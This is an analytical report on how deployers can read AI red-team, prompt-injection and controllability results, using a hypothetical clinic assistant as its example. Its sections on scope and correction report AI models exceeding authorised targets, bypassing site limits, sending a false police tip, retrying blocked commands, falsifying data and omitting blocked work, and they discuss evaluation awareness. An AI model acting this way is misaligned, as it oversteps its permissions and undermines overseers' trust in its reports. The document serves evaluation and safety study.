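| Fable 5.1, web browser | probes and a filter on actions | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two Gray Swan rows are the fairest comparison between developers that the published figures allow. The same firm supplied the attacks, 1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI, and both companies report the chance of success within 15 attempts. Anthropic left its injection probes off while OpenAI had safeguards on, which should have put Fable 5.1 at a disadvantage, so its lead is probably real for these attacks. However, models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse, because entrants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic leaves its own targeted models out of its results, but attacks aimed at earlier OpenAI models might also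 work well against Astra.

Most other pairs of figures are not comparable. In its internal tests, OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated red teamer that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injection. The remaining 0.21% is not directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 9.26%, because the attackers differed as well as the models. Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable either, because the test can change. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changing how the test handled blocked requests. Fable 5.1 looks twice as robust as Opus 5 when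 compared with the July figure, but almost five times as robust when both models take the same version of the test.

A red-team report doesn't always make clear which model the testers attacked. When a blocking classifier stops a request to Fable 5.1, an earlier model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8. That happened to 95% of the valid requests in the older Shade coding test and about 64% in the stronger one. In the stronger test, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the diverted requests, which may have been the most dangerous ones. The coding results are a poor guide for the clinics anyway, because their assistant writes no code. In the Gray Swan set's tool-use scenarios, fallbacks to an earlier model were much rarer, and the attack success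 rate was 0.0% after 15 attempts.

That 0.0% covers data theft, destruction of data, takeover of a system and unauthorised payments. A draft that wrongly told a patient to stop a blood thinner would fall outside those categories, so the clinics would have to test for it themselves. (Agents can also take unauthorised actions when nobody is attacking them, which calls for different tests.)

Red-team results also go out of date quickly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI acknowledging that it had seen regressions in the GPT-6.2 models' resistance to jailbreaks and had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The September figures for Astra may therefore be too high or too low for its successor.

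### Deciding whether an attack worked

In a coding test, software can often check whether a file was deleted or a message sent, but when the result is text, somebody has to judge it. The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what to count as a success. Some models refused and then supplied the harmful material later in the same answer. Others complied with a dangerous request but gave instructions that would not work. One interviewee argued that such instructions are less harmful than they look, but a tester who counts every compliant reply would score them as successes.

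Most of the interviewees used language models or other software to judge the results. One had run a competition with more than two million interactions. They complained that a grading model could score the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and one said that testers seldom check how good the grader is before using it. Eight used some human evaluation, but most of them had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators, and the interviews revealed no common standard for the work. None had brought in experts from outside computer science for their red teaming, so the same approach at the clinics would have programmers judging whether a change to a prescription was dangerous.

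Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about public test sets than about the practice of large developers. But developers have the same trouble. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real decline.

Developers and researchers can also disagree publicly about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek describes Anthropic's 2026 response to a researcher who had shared apparent jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company may be right, but it was judging an attack on its own product. If the two sides had agreed on a written definition of success before the test,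 they would have had less to argue about.

### What a clean result is worth

A failure found by a red team is often said to prove a weakness. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that finding no failures proves very little only when the failure is rare, though the claim is often made without that limit.

Kaur compares two possibilities: that a model fails at some worrying rate, or that it fails half as often. The question is how far a test result should shift the odds between them. If the worrying rate is p and all n independent prompts pass, the odds that the model has the worrying rate are multiplied by

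((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ

The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, into changes in those odds.

| Worrying rate | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | odds fall 13.7-fold | odds fall 6.8-fold |
| 0.5% | fall 3.7-fold | fall 1.8-fold |
| 0.1% | fall 1.3-fold | rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.01% | fall 1.03-fold | rise 1.9-fold |

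A clean run is substantial evidence of safety if the failure rate at issue is 1%, but almost none if it is 0.01%. According to Kaur, in a test of this size a clean run shifts the odds more than a single failure does if the rate is above 0.13%, and less if it is below.

A model that failed 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure counts in the model's favour. Once the worrying rate is above about 0.27%, one failure and no failures both point towards the safer model, though no failures is the better result. Kaur treats separately the question of whether a model can produce a given harm at all. One reproduced failure shows that it can, provided the judging was sound, but no number of prompts without a failure can show that it can't.

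That second question often matters more for attacks. Accidental errors occur at some rate in ordinary use, but someone who has found a working attack will use it again. If one forged letter in 10,000 would work on the clinics' assistant, the low rate offers little protection once that letter is circulating.

By the rule of three, a clean run of 520 prompts puts the failure rate below about 0.6%. By Kaur's formula, testers would need about 92,000 clean prompts to lower the odds tenfold for the clinics' once-in-20,000 error. Prompts that are near copies of each other provide much less information. Two of the practitioners in the interview study complained that AdvBench and another popular set, BeaverTails, repeat the same requests with superficial changes. With Kaur's correction, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide roughly as much information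 as 153 independent ones.

Counting prompts instead of responses can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, and that nobody can calculate the share of responses that were harmful from the published figures.

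Skilled attackers can provide strong evidence without enormous samples. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as after 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% failure rate. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a test informative. The testers need to know how often the same attack works on a model with a known weakness and on one that is acceptably safe, and Kaur says that laboratories almost never report even the first rate. They also can't multiply the evidence by counting messages, because 100 messages from one expert, each shaped by the last reply, are a single trial.

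Kaur's figures of 90% and 10% are illustrative. The rate for acceptable models is hard to measure because testers would first need to agree on which models are acceptable. Results from the stronger Shade attacker illustrate the difficulty. Without probes, it broke 36 to 40 of the 40 coding scenarios on every Claude model tested, so the models' per-scenario rates were similar, but their per-attempt rates ranged from 19% to 91%.

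A clean red-team result is even weaker evidence of safety if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Claude Fable 5.2's outputs expressed this suspicion more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi notes that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

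### Should developers publish the attacks?

A full report, including the attacks, would let outsiders repeat the tests and check how the results were judged. The clinics could find out whether their own filters stop an attack that worked on the model alone. Checking also uncovers mistakes, as when Gray Swan discovered that some runs in earlier Anthropic system cards had used extended reasoning despite being labelled as done without it. Anthropic published corrected results.

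The main argument for keeping attacks secret is that an attack developed against one model can work on others. For its benchmark, Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models. In its browser tests, Anthropic used attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and some still succeeded against later models when those models ran without extra safeguards. Publishing an attack on one developer's model could therefore expose the customers of another developer that had no warning. It would also make the test less useful, since developers could train their models on the published attacks and score well without making the models much safer against new ones.

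These objections apply much less to publishing success rates than to publishing the text of the attacks. Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5.1's failures on the Gray Swan set were concentrated in graphical interfaces, at 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. A deployer can use these figures to decide which feature to leave switched off. They also show attackers roughly where the model is weak, but attackers could have found that out by trying. The case for publishing rates, with the attempts, settings and safeguards behind them, looks much stronger than the case for publishing attacks that still work.

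A developer can share more than rates without releasing everything. It could give deployers a confidential report on the kinds of document and task that proved vulnerable. That would help the clinics, but outsiders could not check it, and customers with little bargaining power might not get it. The developer could also publish an attack once it has a fix, preferably by a date set in advance so that the delay can't become permanent. Deployers would need time to update their own filters before that date.

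Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain test sets under controlled access, mainly to keep developers from tuning their models to the tests. Such a body could also run its attacks against a deployer's system and return only the results. The clinics would learn whether a forged letter gets past their system, but they would not receive a copy of the letter. But the body would hold a large collection of working attacks that criminals would want to steal.

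## How is controllability tested?

Developers have no agreed word for how well a model keeps to its instructions when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) called GPT‑5 "steerable", while in its 2026 announcements the company tends to use "aligned". In the GPT-6 Astra system card, "controllability" means the model's ability to control its own written reasoning. The card reports that this ability has risen, which OpenAI considers undesirable because it makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of misbehaviour.

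The term "controllability" is useful to a deployer only if it refers to properties that someone can test. Five properties cover most of what the clinics need. The model should follow instructions about format and content, put the clinics' instructions above conflicting ones from patients, stay within its authorised scope when it uses tools, stop or accept correction when told to, and behave the same way after an update. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

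### Following instructions about format and content

The simplest test sets a task with explicit requirements, such as a 150-word limit or plain language, and checks the output against each one. Suppose the clinics give their assistant ten such rules and it follows each one 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, 90.4% of drafts will follow all ten rules, and about 960 of the month's 10,000 drafts will break at least one. A benchmark that gives credit for each rule separately would score this assistant at 99%.

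Harvey LAB-AA, the legal benchmark, uses the stricter all-or-nothing count. GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmark's current version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The test also requires legal analysis, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored an instruction.

A deployer also needs to know whether a model that gets something right once will do so again. Few benchmarks report this, but AA-AnalystAgent, which tests work on real spreadsheets and reports, puts each question to the model five times. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The success rate per attempt would be 91% if every question were equally hard, or 62.5% if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong. The clinics would much prefer the second pattern,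 because they could learn which tasks not to give the assistant.

Some older tests can no longer distinguish between the best models. In August 2025, GPT-5 already scored 96.7% on τ2-bench telecom, a test of using software tools.

### Putting the deployer's instructions above the user's

A deployer gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which apply to every conversation. The model should follow these instructions when a user's request conflicts with them. Testers simulate users who try to override the system prompt and count how often they succeed. GPT-6 Astra followed the higher-ranking instructions 99.99% of the time in OpenAI's version of the test, which used the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI calls this test saturated, meaning scores have almost no room to rise.

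The clinics' system prompt forbids the assistant from confirming dose changes. A patient writes that her doctor has lifted this rule and asks the assistant to confirm that she can double her dose. If one message in 100 contained an attempt like this, and OpenAI's rate applied, the assistant would comply about once every eight years.

However, patients don't write like GPT-Red, and most conflicts between their requests and the system prompt are less clear-cut. A patient may ask for a reply in Portuguese when the system prompt requires English, and the clinics might well want the assistant to agree. Testing the assistant with attempted overrides gives little information about how it would handle such requests.

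A model can also fail by obeying the deployer. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested whether models acknowledge being AI when asked about their expertise. Diep gave sixteen models a system prompt that was either neutral or assigned one of four human professions, then asked them the same four questions, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The experiment produced 19,200 responses, with 50 conversations for each combination of model and prompt.

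Under the neutral prompts, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of responses. When the prompt assigned them a profession, they did so in 36.2% of responses on average, ranging from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models described medical school and surgical training they had never had. Diep then added one sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

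The models did not change, so the prompts produced these differences. A developer that tested only the neutral prompt could truthfully report near-perfect disclosure, and the clinics could undo that result by telling their assistant to write as a nurse with 20 years' experience. Diep tried only one wording for each profession and never asked outright whether the respondent was an AI. The study covered sixteen models that anyone can download, and the rates may differ for the closed models that most businesses rent. Still, the clinics would be unwise to assume, without checking, that any tested behaviour will persist under their own prompt.

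### Staying within authorised scope

A model with tools can exceed its authority without breaking a written rule. OpenAI's most prominent test of this uses ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model attacks software with known weaknesses and must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it got in. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI planted a second flag outside the assigned target, in the infrastructure around the test. This flag is about as hard to reach as the flag in one of the benchmark's easier problems. The test measures how often a model attacks something it has no permission to attack when it keeps failing at its task.

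OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The system card gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, so the two documents probably draw on different settings or runs. Astra stayed within the authorised target even though it solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

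OpenAI designed this test after an incident involving the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. It also cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard security tasks, and that finding no failures does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. The number of runs also limits what the result shows. The card reports that Astra did something else in 0.2% of cases on this test, which implies at least 400 runs. By the rule of three, no failures in 400 independent runs would put the true failure rate on tasks like these below 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

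In a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks. The two tests therefore rank the two models in opposite orders, and a buyer who had seen only the 48% and 0% results would think too highly of Astra.

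The thirtyfold drop is the more useful part of that result for the clinics. Their assistant should open only the record of the patient who wrote. When a mother mentions her son's blood test, it also opens his record, because the portal login permits it and no instruction forbids it. An instruction in the system prompt might prevent most of these cases, but restricting the login to the patient's record would prevent them all.

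OpenAI's workplace tests are closer to the clinics' situation. Models work in simulated email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but there is always a safe way to finish the task. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model must pause for the user's approval.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
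|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, but Sol with the policy still did worse than Astra without it. Unlike in Diep's experiment, choosing the better model mattered more than changing the prompt. The last row is the closest published equivalent to the clinics' assistant sending a reply without a clinician's approval. The clinics can't multiply 1.4% by their 10,000 drafts, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes. OpenAI's own products use the policy by default, but a company that builds on the API should expect to write its own.

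To compare models from different developers, OpenAI ran a similar test with one simple set-up and no added protections. Astra had a misaligned outcome in 2.4% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI wrote the test, and its own model, Astra, had the lowest rate. OpenAI notes that each provider's built-in safeguards still differed.

Real incidents also provide evidence about controllability. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that hit an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. Others submitted real forms or accessed public data that normally costs money. Claude Haiku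 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while producing example tasks on randomly chosen pages. The form read, "I may have information regarding this case," according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Haiku's instructions had barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The AI Security Institute had found the same gap, but this case involved a live site. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it unacceptable.

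Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the incidents because nobody has published how many times the models used websites without trouble. One possible cause of the incidents is the models' training. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training exercises that rewarded models for working around the limits on their tools. A model trained this way may treat a real restriction as another obstacle to get past.

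### Stopping and accepting correction

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. It then tells the first model not to try anything similar. OpenAI built a test that begins just after such a refusal. The model passes if it gives up or finds a safer method, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the set-up. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never failed. The launch announcement gives Sol's rate as 0.29% on a "circumvention benchmark", which matches the share of runs in which Sol exploited a weakness and apparently leaves out the retries.

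Astra did less well when the barrier was an ordinary error message or a content restriction. It looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI says that most of the situations were low-stakes and that it had switched off safeguards that would probably have stopped many of these attempts. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra cannot have trained on them.

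At the clinics, the portal blocks access to the record of a patient who has moved to another practice. The assistant finds an old medication list in an attachment and uses it to draft a reply. The assistant hasn't broken into anything, but the clinics blocked the record because they no longer knew what the patient was taking.

Both tests measure the response to an automatic refusal. A clinician who corrects a draft has a slightly different need. The assistant should remove the advice about ibuprofen and still follow the earlier instructions on length and tone. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says Astra keeps track of both, but gives no score for this.

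A model may also misjudge when to stop. In another case from Anthropic's October report, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of an online form. It submitted the form several times, expecting one more confirmation page each time.

Sometimes the surrounding software is at fault. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a security exercise in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried eight times to exit, could not, and looked for other ways to finish. It then attacked an unrelated organisation's machine through an internet connection that the testers had left open by mistake. So the clinics should check that their assistant can hand a message back unanswered, and that staff can cut off its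 access to the portal without the model's cooperation.

### Keeping the same behaviour after an update

Newer models are not reliably easier to control. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 card that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in most of OpenAI's tests, but in September 2026 OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on staying within scope and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Mint's account suggests that progress can reverse because OpenAI had to balance persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised action.

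GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI reports that in two of them it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but a deployer with its own software would have to add similar instructions. At the clinics, the assistant might fail to open a patient's discharge letter, then draft a reply without mentioning the failure.

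Seemingly harmless changes to a model can also cause problems. GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, heavily formatted replies, while GPT-6.2 Astra is brief by default. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise" when they switch. If the clinics had added that instruction to shorten the older model's replies, the newer model might cut the warning about side effects from a draft.

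A developer can also update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched.

Published scores for two versions of a model can leave out most of what matters to an existing customer. If both versions follow a rule 95% of the time but fail on entirely different messages, their scores are the same, yet 5% of messages now produce failures the customer has never seen. A deployer can find these changes by running a saved set of messages through both versions and comparing the two results for each message.

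Suppose the clinics save 400 messages. Only the new version breaks a rule on 18 of them, and only the old version does on 6. Only those 24 messages help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 24 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split of 18 to 6 or worse, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The clinics would have good reason to delay the switch, or at least to read the 18 failures first.

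### When a model recognises a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in deployment as in testing. Researchers check this partly by searching the model's written reasoning for evaluation awareness, meaning remarks that it may be under evaluation.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings and found such remarks in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. In one research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, does not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because the model so often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

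Removing the runs with such remarks helps only a little. If half of the 10,000 runs contained them and all 17 failures fell in the other half, the failure rate in that half would be 0.34%, still far below Sol's. A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, which is a harder problem. thezvi believes that GPT-6 Astra already does this.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less reliable than it is, because it may behave carelessly if it concludes that its environment is simulated. The AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained Astra's simulated attacks, since the model often considered that the environment might be fake. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before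 acting outside their scope.

A more realistic test makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model produce a new ending with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, far less than in Apollo's settings but more than Sol's 2.8%. Excluding every case in which either model showed this awareness increased the fall to 57%, so awareness that the models put into words does not explain the improvement. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching more often for passwords and other credentials.

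The simulation was good but not perfect. When a grading model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's coding differs from customers' work.

The clinics could use the method by replaying last month's patient messages through a copy of the portal that cannot send anything. Real patients wrote those messages, so they would give the model fewer clues that it was in a test. The copy would also have to reproduce the portal's delays and error messages, because a model could detect their absence.

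## Which results help a deployer most?

A test result is useful to a deployer if it could change one of three decisions: whether to deploy the model, which safeguards to add, or what to tell end users. If the clinics would switch the assistant on whether its error rate is 1.5% or 2%, they don't need to know which it is. A result that confirms their plan is still useful if a different result would have changed it.

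| Result | Decision it could change | What the clinics might do |
|---|---|---|
| Material errors in drafts for their own patients | Whether to deploy | Launch, delay, or limit the assistant to some kinds of message |
| Share of faulty drafts that clinicians catch | Whether to deploy; safeguards | Add a second check for messages about medicines |
| Unsupported claims when the model works from documents | Whether to deploy | Pick two or three models to test |
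| Wrong answers from memory | Safeguards, occasionally | Make the assistant abstain when the record has no answer |
| Success of instructions hidden in documents | Safeguards | Keep uploaded letters away from the assistant |
| Messages sent without authorisation | Safeguards | Remove the assistant's ability to send |
| Failure to mention blocked work | Safeguards; what to tell clinicians | Show a warning when the assistant could not open the record |
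| New failures after an update | Whether to deploy the new version | Stay on the old version for now |
| Kinds of question where errors cluster | What to tell end users | Tell clinicians which drafts to check line by line |

The clinics have to produce the first two results themselves. Some of the others don't need to be precise. For example, if the clinics would lose nothing by removing the assistant's ability to send messages, they should remove it whether the model sends unauthorised messages in 1.4% of tests or 0.1%.

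### What practitioners use

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States about benchmarks. Eight worked on products, among them a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure of quality. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One software developer had seen benchmarks lead colleagues to make minor code changes, but never to launch a product or hold one back. The technology officer's company checked outputs by hand and used no benchmarks, since none covered the kinds of data its customers cared about.

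The sample is small and the interviews date from September 2024. Still, the product staff complained that the published scores were seldom relevant to the decision they had to make, and clinics would have much the same complaint.

Evidence on what people want from a model's documentation is more indirect. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looks at popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of 18 popular model cards, 17 contained a code example, while 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Popularity is a weak guide to what readers need, because people download a famous developer's models whatever the cards contain. A code example also helps an engineer try a model but doesn't help a clinic manager decide whether to trust it. Liao and Vaughan pointed out such differences between readers in 2023, though they were proposing research and had not surveyed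 users.

A buyer cannot treat a thorough model card as a sign of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports only a weak link between the completeness of 500 model cards and the models' performance.

### From benchmark scores to real use

The most detailed evidence on how benchmark scores carry over to real use comes from medicine. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify a patient's condition. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the queries, and to 64% when the exchange ran over several messages. Real users with a model's help identified the condition 34% of the time, no better than people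 without a model.

Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could have closed about half the 61-point gap by using patients' own words and longer conversations. The other half depends on what people do with the answers, which no set of test questions can measure. They caution that the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The 34% figure does not predict results in the clinics, where a clinician reads each draft before a patient does.

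They also propose five questions a deployer can ask of any benchmark: who wrote the examples, whether each one contains all the information needed, whether there is one message or a conversation, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the testers measured. For the clinics, a test built from complete, doctor-written cases would fail on the first two.

Early results for patient messages varied widely even within one specialty. In a GPT-4 study described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, specialists judged between 54% and 90% of replies appropriate, depending on the branch of eye medicine. *What's Going On With Me* tested GPT-4 on letters explaining hospital discharge notes to patients. Medical errors appeared in 2.5% of sentences about high blood pressure and 4.5% of those about diabetic kidney disease, a difference that could be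 due to chance.

The Mayo Clinic comparison suggested that newer systems write better drafts, but a 2026 Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-portal conversations found that AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Shryock, who describes the study in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, also reports that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. The study doesn't establish this, because the researchers measured how closely drafts matched physicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) lists actual editing time as a subject for future work.

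General scores can also mislead in law. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the law questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly, which suggests that the models had partly learned the wording. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between getting the answer right, finding a relevant source and citing it faithfully. For example, a model can accurately quote a real judgment that has no force in the client's jurisdiction.

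Sun and colleagues describe an older audit that tested commercial legal research tools for hallucination and accuracy. Because it tested finished products, it was closer to what a law firm needs than any exam score, although it did not test lawyers using the tools. The newer Harvey LAB-AA uses whole assignments but still tests the model without the lawyer who would check its work.

Customer service has much less evidence of this kind. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, but none in customer service, and finds that systems with strong scores often failed to deliver reliable practical benefits. General rates may predict little in customer service because many answers depend on one company's rules. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply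 for a discount after flying. A general benchmark is unlikely to include the airline's refund policy.

### What errors would cost the clinics

Suppose that 2% of the assistant's 10,000 monthly drafts contain a material error, meaning one that could affect a patient's care. Clinicians catch 70% of those 200 drafts, and 60 go out. If 5% of the 60 cause a loss, averaging €400, the clinics can expect three losses a month, at a total cost of €1,200. The general formula is:

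expected monthly cost = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance of a loss × average loss

| Error rate | Catch rate | Faulty replies sent | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 60 | €1,200 |
| 0.8% | 70% | 24 | €480 |
| 4% | 70% | 120 | €2,400 |
| 2% | 90% | 20 | €400 |
| 2% | one third | 133 | €2,667 |
| 4% | one third | 267 | €5,333 |

The clinics would estimate €480 if they mistook a per-claim error rate of 0.8%, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 Thinking, for a rate per reply. A wrong catch rate can distort the estimate more. If the clinics believe their staff catch 90% of errors but they actually catch 70%, the real cost is three times the estimate. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians caught about a third of errors.

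Few studies measure catch rates in daily work. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 141 used AI to write up their consultations. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the notes, and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. The doctors could not report the errors they had missed. Staff may also avoid an error without noticing it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a Dutch hospital, clinicians started from a blank reply instead of the draft in 42% of 919 cases. If the hospital counted discarded drafts as catches, its catch rate would fall as staff used more of the drafts, even if they checked as carefully as before.

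The €400 average also leaves out disasters. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks for counting errors without regard to their size. Suppose one in 10,000 faulty replies sent leads to a claim for €2 million. The clinics would face such a claim only about once in 14 years, but the risk would add €12,000 to the expected monthly cost, ten times all the other costs combined.

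That addition could decide whether the human check is worth having. At one minute per draft and €60 an hour, checking costs €10,000 a month. It stops 140 faulty replies, which on the original figures saves only €2,800. With the rare claims included, it saves €30,800. The clinics could not estimate a one-in-10,000 event from their own records, so this is where a developer's evidence about severe failures would help them most. (Neither figure includes harm to patients who never make a claim.)

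### Testing 300 drafts

The clinics can replace the assumed 2% with a measurement. They take 300 drafts at random from an ordinary month, before anyone has edited them, and two clinicians check each draft against the patient's record, using a written definition of a material error. They find six faulty drafts, which is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. The expected monthly cost, excluding the rare claims, is therefore between about €550 and €2,600.

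Whether the clinics need a narrower range for the error rate depends on whether it could change their decision. Suppose the assistant saves them €3,000 a month after paying for the model and the checking. Leaving the rare claims aside, if staff catch 70% of errors, the assistant pays for itself until the error rate reaches 5%, which is above the whole range. If staff catch only a third of errors, it stops paying for itself at 2.25%, well inside the range. So the clinics would probably learn more by testing their reviewers than by checking another 300 drafts.

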